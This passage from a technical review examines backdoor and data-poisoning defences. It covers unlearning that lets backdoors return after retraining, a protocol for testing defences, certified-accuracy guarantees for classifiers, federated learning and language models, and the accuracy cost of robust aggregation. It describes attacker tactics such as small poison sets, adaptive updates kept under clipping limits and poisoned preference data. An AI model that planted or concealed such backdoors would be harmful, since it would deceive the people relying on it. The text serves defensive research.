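Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. When they retrained models repaired by three leading methods, the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. They also pointed out that the remedy proposed by Min and colleagues has to reconstruct something like the trigger, which is hard when the backdoor uses much the same features as the normal task. Zhu, Wei and colleagues' own repair kept the ASR low after retraining, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.31 percentage points.

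Models that process both images and text have the same weakness. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in models repaired with earlier methods. The paper's own method considerably slowed the backdoor's return but didn't prevent it.

Another defence is to plant a second backdoor and train the model to ignore it, in the hope that the model will also unlearn the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor from a language model can remove others. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a similar method on a retriever, the component that finds documents for a search agent. The retriever fully learned and then fully unlearned the planted backdoor, but the original one remained. A defender who checked only the planted backdoor would have thought the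 repair had worked. Unlearning may spread only between similar backdoors, or language models and retrievers may differ. Nobody has yet tested both explanations on the same models.

### A test protocol

The following steps are for a tester who has a proposed defence and can poison models on purpose. Each prevents a particular mistake.

1. Write down the threat model before running anything, including what the defender knows and how they will choose the settings. Otherwise the tester can pick the attack that suits the defence, or tune it with an ASR that no real defender could measure. Rival defences should get the same amount of tuning.

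2. Train a matched clean model for each setup and show it the same triggered inputs, so as not to blame poison for mistakes that a clean model makes too.

3. Repeat every run with several random seeds and publish the spread, to avoid mistaking luck for an improvement. If a defence's ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five runs still has a standard error of about 9 points. A lead of 10 points over a rival then means little.

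4. Use attacks that differ in kind: false and correct labels, obvious and faint triggers, one large push and many small ones. This shows whether the defence handles more than the attack it was built for. Then add an adaptive attacker. If the server shrinks updates above a certain length, for example, the attacker should keep every update just below it. A failed adaptive attack is only as convincing as the effort that went into it, so the tester should describe what they tried.

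5. Run the defence on clean data or a clean model, and compare the accuracy with that of the same model without the defence. This reveals damage that a tester might otherwise put down to the poison.

6. Report accuracy for each class, because a repair can ruin one class while the average stays the same.

7. Train the defended model further and measure the ASR again, first after clean training and then after training with a few poisoned examples. Do the same to the matched clean model. If the backdoor returns much faster in the defended model, the defence had only suppressed it. The clean training matters too, since in the experiment by Hu and colleagues the backdoor became more effective after clean fine-tuning.

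8. Measure the running time and memory on the same hardware with and without the defence, so that nobody recommends one that is too slow to use. Zhang and colleagues found that FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging. Dao and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds against 0.35, or 1.7 times as long. Such a difference probably reflects the software and what each team timed as much as the method, so the code should be public.

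Computing time limits how much of this a small team can do, but a useful version is feasible. The successful runs by Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half each on average. Five attacks with five seeds each produce 25 poisoned models, and five clean models bring the total to 30. Running each model with and without the defence takes 60 runs. At that average, they would take just under four days on one machine. Retraining would add more time, and a dataset as large as ImageNet-1K would take much longer.

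### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

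NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance. It gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and describes possible defences and their limits, but it sets no pass mark for models.

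## Can accuracy be guaranteed against poisoning?

A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. *Certified accuracy* avoids this problem because it rests on a proof that covers all attacks up to a stated size, including new ones.

For each test input xᵢ, the developer computes a certificate ρ(xᵢ), a number of poisoned examples that provably can't change the model's answer. Certified accuracy at a budget of r examples is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose certificate is at least r:

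certified accuracy(r) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and ρ(xᵢ) ≥ r]

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same definition to classifiers that learn a new task from a handful of examples. If certified accuracy is 80% at a budget of 100, accuracy on that test set can't fall below 80%, whichever 100 examples the attacker uses. Testing with known attacks gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If the most damaging known attack lowers accuracy to 90%, the worst possible attack leaves it between 80% and 90%.

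### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the best-known way to obtain such certificates for deep networks. The developer splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the front and move all the others to different parts.

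Training on the same part has to produce the same model every time, so the developer sorts the examples and fixes the random seed. To classify a new input, the developer runs all k models and takes the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

The certificate holds because each training example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing an example can change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. After r additions or removals, the gap has narrowed by at most 2r, so the winner stays ahead as long as 2r is smaller than the original gap. The same argument covers every other class, since each starts at least as far behind as the runner-up.

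If class c wins with n_c votes, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the term 1[c′ < c] subtracts one vote from the gap if the rival class would win a tie.

Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 models, and 600 of them label a photo "stop", 350 "speed limit" and 50 something else, so "stop" leads by 250 votes. An attacker who adds 124 examples can at most narrow the vote to 476 to 474, and "stop" still wins. With 125, the vote can be tied at 475 each, and the tie rule decides. The ensemble therefore withstands at least 124 added examples. It withstands only half as many altered ones, because altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models.

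The carmaker can do this calculation on data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker added up to 124 photos, removing them wouldn't change the answer, so the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given on clean data.

The proof assumes that one bad example gives the attacker full control of a model, so it doesn't depend on what the poison looks like or how neural networks learn. That assumption is usually far too pessimistic.

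### How certified accuracy falls as the budget grows

As the budget grows, the inputs with the closest votes lose their guarantee first. No certificate can exceed k/2, because an attacker who controls more than half the models can outvote the rest. The table gives three points on the curve for each of Levine and Feizi's ensembles: accuracy with no attack, the number of added or removed examples at which certified accuracy is 50%, and the largest certificate possible.

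| Data | Models | Accuracy with no attack | Changes at which certified accuracy is 50% | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | – | 500 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 25 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 50 |

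On MNIST, 509 changes amount to 0.85% of the training set, while nine changes on CIFAR-10 amount to 0.018%. Nine is too few to cover even the attack by Shafahi and colleagues that used about 50 poison images against a fully retrained network. Using more models raises the maximum number of changes the guarantee can cover, but each model then learns from fewer images and the models agree less often. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy is below 50% even without an attack.

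The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then safely learn features from the whole set of unlabelled images, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays above 50% until the attacker has flipped about 392 labels.

These figures are from 2020, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained larger certificates by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of about n examples produces about N/n voters, so if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.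 Large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

### Certificates for backdoors

Deep Partition Aggregation guarantees that poison doesn't change the ensemble's answer to a given input, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it. This protects against a backdoor only if the sticker doesn't fool a model trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states. That condition can fail, since Dao and colleagues found triggers that fooled a clean model up to 60% of the time. A carmaker who doesn't know what the sticker looks like also can't count the ensemble's votes on stickered signs in advance.

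More recent certificates cover an attacker who alters both the training data and the input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to both the training images and the test image. The noise masks small alterations, which limits how far the attacker can shift the vote, and they calculate that limit.

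On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, one method certifies more than 45% of test images when the attacker alters 2% of the training set. The earlier method it is compared with certifies no images once the attacker alters more than 0.5%. But 45% is a weak guarantee on this task, because a program that always answers "1" would be right about half the time and poisoning could not change its answer.

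The certificate also covers only very small triggers. The attacker may change each image by a distance of at most 1, the equivalent of turning one pixel from black to white. The white nine-pixel square in Khan and Abusaqer's experiments can change an image by a distance of 3. Rose and Oprea needed 10,000 trained models for MNIST, and they note that their certificates might be stronger if they used information specific to the dataset or the learner.

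*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) makes such certificates easier to build. The output of a differentially private method depends very little on any one person's data, and so also very little on any one poisoned example. The paper calculates separately how far an attacker can shift the training and the test input, then combines the two results into one guarantee. A developer can then, for example, combine partition voting with noise at test time. The experiments again use MNIST and CIFAR-10, so nobody has yet shown that such guarantees are useful for large models.

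### A vote among federated models

In federated learning, one malicious participant can poison any number of its own examples or send the server an arbitrary update. A guarantee that holds only up to a fixed number of poisoned examples therefore doesn't help. The usual aggregation rules don't guarantee accuracy either, because they limit how far malicious updates can move the weights but not which answers change.

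Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, count malicious participants instead. From n participants, the server repeatedly draws k at random and trains a complete shared model with each group. The resulting models then vote. If m participants are malicious, the share of groups that include at least one of them is

s = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from n. At worst, every model from those groups switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer is safe if the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2s, which is the same argument as for poisoned examples.

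If 20 of 1,000 participants are malicious and each group has 10 members, about 18% of the possible groups contain at least one malicious participant, so the winning label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on MNIST in this setting and reported a certified accuracy of 88%. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the 500 models cover only a sample of the possible groups. A single shared model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero as soon as one participant is malicious.

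Certified accuracy reaches zero at 61 malicious participants because the required lead is then almost 94 points, which even a unanimous vote of 500 models can't establish at the chosen confidence level.

The method suits small groups better than networks of phones. If 0.1% of phones are malicious, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, a model trained with 1,000 phones has a 63% chance of including at least one malicious phone. The certificate guarantees nothing once more than half the models may be affected, so each model could learn from at most about 690 phones.

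Some organisations keep their own trained models and let a server combine only the answers. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for this case when the server combines the models' probabilities by a trimmed mean. If 4 of 17 participants may send false answers, the guarantee applies only when the leading class is ahead by at least 5.6 times the standard deviation between the honest models' probabilities. Since no lead can exceed 1, the standard deviation must be below about 0.18, so the guarantee is useful only when the honest models largely agree.

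### Certificates for language models

A language model's response is harder to certify than a label, because changing one word changes the context for all later words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. *Stability* means the attacker can't change the response at all, and *validity* means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful response.

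Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a response, and 8 choose "You", 7 "To" and 5 "First". One changed vote is enough to make "To" win, which is probably harmless. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to change six votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates how many votes the attacker has to change for any target word.

In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. Choosing among 150 tools, the ensemble of these copies picked the right one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different tool.

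This certificate is much larger than Levine and Feizi's nine changes on CIFAR-10, but it isn't a certified accuracy, because it applies to whichever tool the ensemble chose, right or wrong. The two published figures show only that between 17% and 67% of the calls were both correct and certified against 248 changes.

Ghitu and Wicker also trained ensembles of 20 models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows the share of prompts for which the first token of the response is safe, as the number of poisoned preference pairs grows. (They used slightly different sampling settings for stability and validity.)

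| Model and guarantee | 1 pair | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, stability | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B, validity | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, stability | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, validity | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |

The guarantees weaken quickly after the first token. For OLMo-1B, the opening of the output that an attacker provably can't change averages about six tokens with one poisoned pair and half a token with nine.

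Certificates of this kind usually allow for an attacker who chooses a different set of poison for each test input, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. When Ghitu and Wicker calculated what one set of nine poisoned pairs could do to a batch of 100 prompts, the share with a valid first token rose to between 92.6% and 99.0% across three models.

### What no learner can guarantee

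Better methods can't remove every limit on certified accuracy. Kearns and Li (1993) studied *malicious noise*, in which the attacker gets to replace each training example with probability η. They proved that no learner can reliably keep its error below η/(1 − η) on every data distribution, however much data or computing power it has. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true rule and that the learner has at least two rules to choose between.

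An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose an attacker controls a share η of the training data, and a rare road sign makes up a share ε of all inputs. The learner can't know beforehand whether the sign means "stop" or "give way". Correctly labelled photos of it make up (1 − η)ε of the training data, and the attacker uses the whole share η for photos of the same sign with the other label. If these two shares are equal, half the photos of the sign have each label, and the learner can't tell which half is labelled correctly. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Solving η = (1 − η)ε for ε gives η/(1 − η), or about 1.01% if the attacker controls 1% of the data. So nobody can promise 99.5% accuracy on every kind of data against such an attacker.

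An attacker who knows which input to target can do more damage. Suppose there are 20 such rare signs, each making up about 1% of inputs, and an attacker with 1% of the data can spoil any one of them. If the attacker has to choose the poison without knowing the test photo, the error is about 1%. An attacker who knows the photo can poison whichever rare sign it shows, so about 20% of inputs are vulnerable.

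Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, prove the general result for two-class problems. The attacker sees the test input and may replace up to a share η of the training examples, which were originally drawn independently at random. If some rule available to the learner makes no mistakes, the best achievable error is on the order of d × η, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. One learner achieves this error on all distributions, and no learner can do better on all of them.

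When even the best available rule has a nonzero error rate, OPT, Hanneke and colleagues' learner has an error of at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order d × η. They also show that the constant can't be 1 for any learner that doesn't use randomness, because some attack raises its error to at least twice OPT.

For large neural networks, d is in the millions or more, so d × η exceeds 1 at any realistic poison rate and the theorem gives no guarantee. Certificates for MNIST are possible because handwritten digits are much easier to learn than the worst case, and because the developer computes the certificate from the actual votes.

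### Is certified accuracy the "true" trustworthy accuracy?

Certified accuracy fits the definition of trustworthy accuracy well because a proof backs it for a stated threat model. But the proof can't show that the threat model is realistic. A developer who bought 50,000 photos from one supplier and added 200 from the public knows how many an outsider could have poisoned. That number is unknown when a developer collects text from the web, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor.

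The guaranteed figure can also be far below what the model would achieve under a real attack. Ghitu and Wicker tested their 20-model ensembles against an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to insert a chosen name, such as Tesla, into responses. At that rate, nearly every model's share of the data contains poison, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Yet the ensemble reduced the attack's success rate on OLMo-1B from 48.9% to 5.7%.

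Part of the gap comes from the assumption that one bad example controls a whole model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's vote. The attacker's best plan is then to change the set of votes that alters the winner with the fewest flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, this method certified predictions against a median of 219 flipped labels with 10 models, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type.

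That is a gain of about 26.5%, but the new certificate is still smaller than the 392 Levine and Feizi had already reached with a different type of classifier. The gain shows that the standard calculation can badly understate an ensemble's robustness. The calculation covers only flipped labels, and is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

A certificate also does not rule out harm outside the task and threat model it covers. If a carmaker outsources the training, a dishonest firm can edit the weights after the votes are counted. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned all 500 tool-using models from the same public model, so a backdoor planted during its pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, would affect every model in the vote. And a certified answer may be wrong, as some of the tool calls in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment were.

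Defenders of certified accuracy can reply that other measures depend on a threat model too. An attack success rate describes only the attacks that somebody tried, with the amounts of poison they used. A certified accuracy curve covers every attack of each size, and readers can pick the size they consider realistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues add that defences without proofs have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate that is too low is still a valid lower bound, and a better proof can raise it without retraining the model.

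This is a good answer to the complaint that certificates are too low, but it doesn't help a developer choose a budget. Certified accuracy is therefore most useful where someone can limit and count what outsiders contribute, as in a consortium of known hospitals. It can also help with individual decisions. Ghitu and Wicker suggest an agent about to transfer money could show the user how many poisoned examples it would take to change the payment details, so the user can check payments with weak guarantees.

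## How much accuracy does protection cost?

A defence can lower a model's accuracy even when nobody attacks it. The loss ranges from nothing measurable to more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy falls when developers discard clean data that looks suspicious, train each model on less data, damage a model while repairing it, or add noise to protect people's privacy.

### Smaller training sets and imperfect repairs

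Certified voting lowers accuracy because each model trains on less data, and the size of the loss depends on the task. With about 50 images per model, Levine and Feizi's ensembles reached 95.85% accuracy on MNIST but only 44.52% on CIFAR-10. Even with 1,000 images per model, their CIFAR-10 ensemble was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network in BackdoorBench, although the two used different network designs.

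Repairing a poisoned model lowers its accuracy because the repair changes weights that the model also uses for normal answers. The damage can be hard to see because it may affect a single class, as Song and colleagues found, or written answers that a multiple-choice test doesn't check.

A repair can also fail to restore a model's accuracy. FedRecover, a defence for federated learning, tries to reconstruct the model that training would have produced without the malicious participants. Retraining with all the remaining participants would take a lot of computation, so the server estimates most of the honest updates from saved ones. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of 50 defences, tested FedRecover on four datasets. On MNIST, the recovered model reached 91%, one point below the original. It was 11 points below on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10, where the estimates were less accurate. On these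 two datasets, recovery was incomplete even without an attack.

Some of this loss was avoidable. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while restarting training with only the honest participants reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

### Honest updates that look like attacks

Robust aggregation rules lose accuracy mainly by ignoring honest participants whose data are unusual. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example. Suppose 21 honest participants send updates for one weight, 11 of them −1 and 10 of them +1. The average is about −0.05, but both the median and Krum give −1, so the ten participants who sent +1 have no influence.

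They then trained models on MNIST with 20 participants and no attackers. They made some digits much rarer than others, and gave participants either the same mix of digits or different mixes. The table shows test accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | Same mix | Different mixes | Different mixes, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
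| Median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting guess. With *bucketing*, the server averages random pairs of updates before applying the rule, so the rule's inputs are more alike. But one malicious update corrupts the average for its whole pair, so the share of bad inputs can double.

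When the participants' data differed, the models trained with Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been skewed in the same way, because a model that recognizes only three of ten equally common digits can't score much above 30%. The median's 80.36% accuracy therefore greatly overstates how useful its model is to anyone who needs the rare digits.

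Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no training method can avoid this problem in every case. Let δ be the malicious share of participants. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient, computed on all its own data, and the average honest gradient. For any training method, there is a learning problem on which the final error exceeds the best possible error by at least the order of

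δζ² / μ

where μ measures how firmly the honest data hold the model in place. Training for longer doesn't help.

A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose 100 hospitals share a model, and each hospital's error grows with the square of the distance between one weight and the value that suits its patients. For 90 hospitals, that value is 0. The other ten appear to be children's hospitals, and their updates pull the weight towards 10. The best shared value is the average, 1, if those ten are honest, but the best value for the honest hospitals is 0 if the ten are malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it must set the weight to the same value, which will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the ten hospitals pull towards 20 instead, this unavoidable distance doubles and the squared error quadruples.

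The server can still choose which mistake to risk. If it takes the plain average, it loses no accuracy when everyone is honest, but the ten can poison the model if they are malicious. If it ignores the ten, it is safe from them, but if they are honest children's hospitals, they get a worse model.

The same researchers' bound for malicious drift had the same form, with random noise in place of ζ². Running averages reduce that noise but not ζ², because ζ² comes from differences between participants' data that persist from round to round. A children's hospital, for example, treats children in every round.

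The bound describes a worst case that can sometimes be avoided. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can still reach the best model if one model can fit every honest participant's data at once and the malicious share is small enough. Large neural networks often have enough weights to fit all the data. The honest updates then shrink towards zero during training, so an attack stands out. Where honest updates do differ, *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing aggregation rules, offers steps similar to bucketing that make the updates more alike before they are aggregated. The server's operator may also have information beyond the updates, such as a clean dataset or knowledge gained from visiting the hospitals.

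### The trade-off for inputs altered at test time

A better-known trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from defending against evasion attacks, in which small changes to an input fool a model. Developers train the model on deliberately altered images, which often lowers its accuracy on unaltered ones because it has to stop relying on fine details that are informative but easy to alter. This loss can occur even if every training example is genuine and comes from one trusted source.

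In the hospital example, nobody alters an input after training. The model loses accuracy because the server doesn't know which hospitals to trust, and this loss would disappear if the server could check that the ten hospitals were honest. The accuracy lost to evasion training therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy lost to a poisoning defence.

### Costs measured without an attack

*Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) compared eight aggregation rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten honest participants and no attack. The participants held either similar or different data. The paper's own rule, also called Fed-Credit, gives more weight to participants whose models have stayed close to the shared one. The top row of the table gives accuracy under plain averaging, and the other rows show how many percentage points each rule lost relative to it, with a minus sign marking a gain.

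| Aggregation rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (accuracy) | 97.63% | 96.43% | 68.99% | 68.64% |
| Geometric median | −0.18 | 0.20 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Fed-Credit | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Median | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.30 | 3.35 | 7.90 | 6.19 |
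| Krum | 1.99 | 11.13 | 10.79 | 9.55 |
| FLTrust | 10.78 | 24.17 | 22.08 | 21.80 |

On MNIST with different data, FLTrust, Krum and Multi-Krum reached 72.26%, 85.30% and 93.08% accuracy, while the other rules were near 96%. The smallest differences in the table are within sampling error for 10,000 test images, so several of these rules cause no measurable loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that Krum and Multi-Krum lose accuracy because they use only one or a few updates per round.

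Krum's loss grew from 2 to 11 points on MNIST when the participants' data differed, as the theory would suggest, but it didn't grow on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging lost only 0.35 points on CIFAR-10, so the way the data was split may have been too mild to matter. The split also explains why the median lost less than a point in this experiment but 18 points in the one by Karimireddy and colleagues, who made the data far more uneven.

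FLTrust's 24-point loss of accuracy isn't typical. With no attack, FLTrust was only 0.02 points less accurate than plain averaging in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, but their participants trained only the last layer of a network that could already recognise images. Chen and colleagues trained whole networks for 100 rounds and found that FLTrust learned more slowly than the other rules. More rounds might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

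Papers on more recent defences report small losses in accuracy, although they don't all measure the same thing. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a defence called CRAFT, whose accuracy stays close to that of plain averaging on three datasets when nobody attacks. In that test, all participants had similar data, which is the easiest case. Shrestha and Joshi's screening method lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points when participants' data differed strongly.

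*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts updates into groups and combines each group separately, so that honest and malicious updates don't mix. It reports an average accuracy gap of about 0.8% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 between the defended model under attack and plain averaging with no attack. That gap includes any damage the attack still did, so the defence alone probably lowers accuracy by less. MUDGUARD also uses cryptography to hide the updates from the servers, and a round of training on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

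*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) likewise measured average accuracy loss under attack, which was less than 4%. Its system uses proofs to let outsiders check that the server applied the robust rule, and these take minutes to produce and verify.

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, calls the standing loss from discarding honest updates a "robustness tax" and proposes a rule that avoids it. The server measures each update's squared distance from the median update and converts it into a score z, which shows how unusual that distance is. It then multiplies the participant's normal weight by

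exp(−2 × max(0, z − 3))

An update with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight, and one with a score of 4 keeps about 14% of it. If no score exceeds 3, the result is exactly the plain average, so the defence does not reduce accuracy.

As the hospital example suggests, a server that leaves moderately unusual updates alone also leaves moderately malicious ones alone. On CIFAR-10, with three malicious participants out of ten, FedTether was 72.4% accurate and plain averaging was 9.4% accurate when the attackers sent large random noise. Against a stealthy attack, FedTether was about as accurate as plain averaging, at 68.5% and 68.1% respectively. Al-Masri argues that an update that scores below 3 can do only limited harm, but didn't test attackers who tried to stay below that score, and small malicious changes can add up over many rounds.

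### When participants also need privacy

In federated learning, a server can still extract private information from participants' updates. Participants can prevent this by adding random noise to each update, but the noise lowers accuracy and makes malicious updates harder to detect.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) reduces this double loss of accuracy with a method called CafCor. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number generator. In every round, one of them adds noise from the generator to its update and the other subtracts the same noise. The server receives two noisy updates, but the shared noise cancels when it adds them. Each participant also adds a little noise of its own, and the server uses a robust rule designed for noisy updates.

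Their theory describes the trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy. Let d be the number of weights in the model, n the number of participants and f the number of malicious ones. The privacy budget ε is smaller when the protection is stricter. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the error caused by the noise is on the order of

- d / (n²ε²) if participants trust the server to add the noise and nobody is malicious
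- (f + 1)d / (n²ε²) with CafCor
- d / (nε²) if participants trust nobody and each adds all its own noise

With 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor's error is about six times as large as the error with a trusted server. If participants trust nobody, the error is 100 times as large as with a trusted server. The error also includes a term that grows with the share of malicious participants and with the differences between participants' data, as in the bound by Karimireddy and colleagues.

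In tests with these numbers, CafCor reached 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. When participants trusted nobody, training rarely exceeded 30%. Robustness therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy beyond the loss from privacy. That loss was large, since ordinary models reach about 98% on MNIST. When the malicious participants also shared their secrets with the server, accuracy on MNIST fell by another 8 points.

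These figures come from a favourable setting in which all honest participants had similar data. The formal privacy guarantee was also weak. The privacy budget for MNIST was 27.8, which allows one participant's data to change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of up to e^27.8, or about a trillion. A stricter budget would require more noise and lower the accuracy further.

### When a defence pays for itself

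Suppose a carmaker has a poisoned road-sign classifier that is right on 95% of clean photos and 2% of photos with the trigger. A defended version is right on 92% and 88%. The defence adds 3 errors per 100 clean photos and prevents 86 per 100 triggered ones. If a share p of all photos contain the trigger and every error counts equally, the defence pays when

0.86p > 0.03(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 3.4%. Few attackers could put stickers on one sign in thirty.

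Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Suppose one photo in 10,000 contains the trigger. Over a million photos, the defence causes about 30,000 more ordinary errors and prevents 86 triggered ones. The defence reduces total harm if a triggered error does more than about 350 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may well be true if an ordinary error means misreading a parking sign and a triggered one means driving past a stop sign.

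This assumes that the carmaker knows the model is poisoned. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that an honest model would also be right on 95% of photos without the defence and 92% with it. If a triggered error does H times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence pays when

H > 0.03(1 − pq) / (0.86pq)

The table shows the approximate value that H must exceed.

| Share of triggered photos | Model certainly poisoned | 1 chance in 10 | 1 chance in 100 |
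|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 35 | 350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 350 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 1 in a million | 35,000 | 350,000 | 3.5 million |

The required harm depends on p and q only through their product, so a tenfold drop in either raises it about tenfold. The accuracy lost to the defence matters just as much. If the defence lowered accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 3, every number in the table would be a tenth as large, and a defence that lost no accuracy would always be worth using. The carmaker should therefore look for a defence that loses less accuracy before arguing about how likely an attack is.

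The carmaker can measure the 3 points but has to guess most of the other inputs. The 88% holds only for triggers somebody has tested. An attacker also chooses when to use a trigger, and would probably do so when an error does the most damage, so H should be based on the worst triggered errors rather than typical ones.

### Which model is the right baseline?

People who favour defences object to counting the 3 points as a loss. They can argue that the 95% belongs to a poisoned model, which nobody should want whatever its score. An attack can also make the defended model the more accurate one. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment with different data, Krum lost 11 points when all ten participants were honest. When three of them sent reversed updates, Krum reached 82.65% accuracy and plain averaging reached 21.08%.

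This is a good argument when an attack is under way, but most models are probably not poisoned. For those, the right baseline is an undefended model trained on clean data, and the lost accuracy is a real cost that users bear every day. The attack may never come. *Decoding FL Defenses* simulated a language model with about 300,000 participants and found that an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of them were malicious. Even 2% would be about 6,000 devices. (Shejwalkar and colleagues did measure losses at much smaller shares on other datasets, and neither result covers backdoors.)

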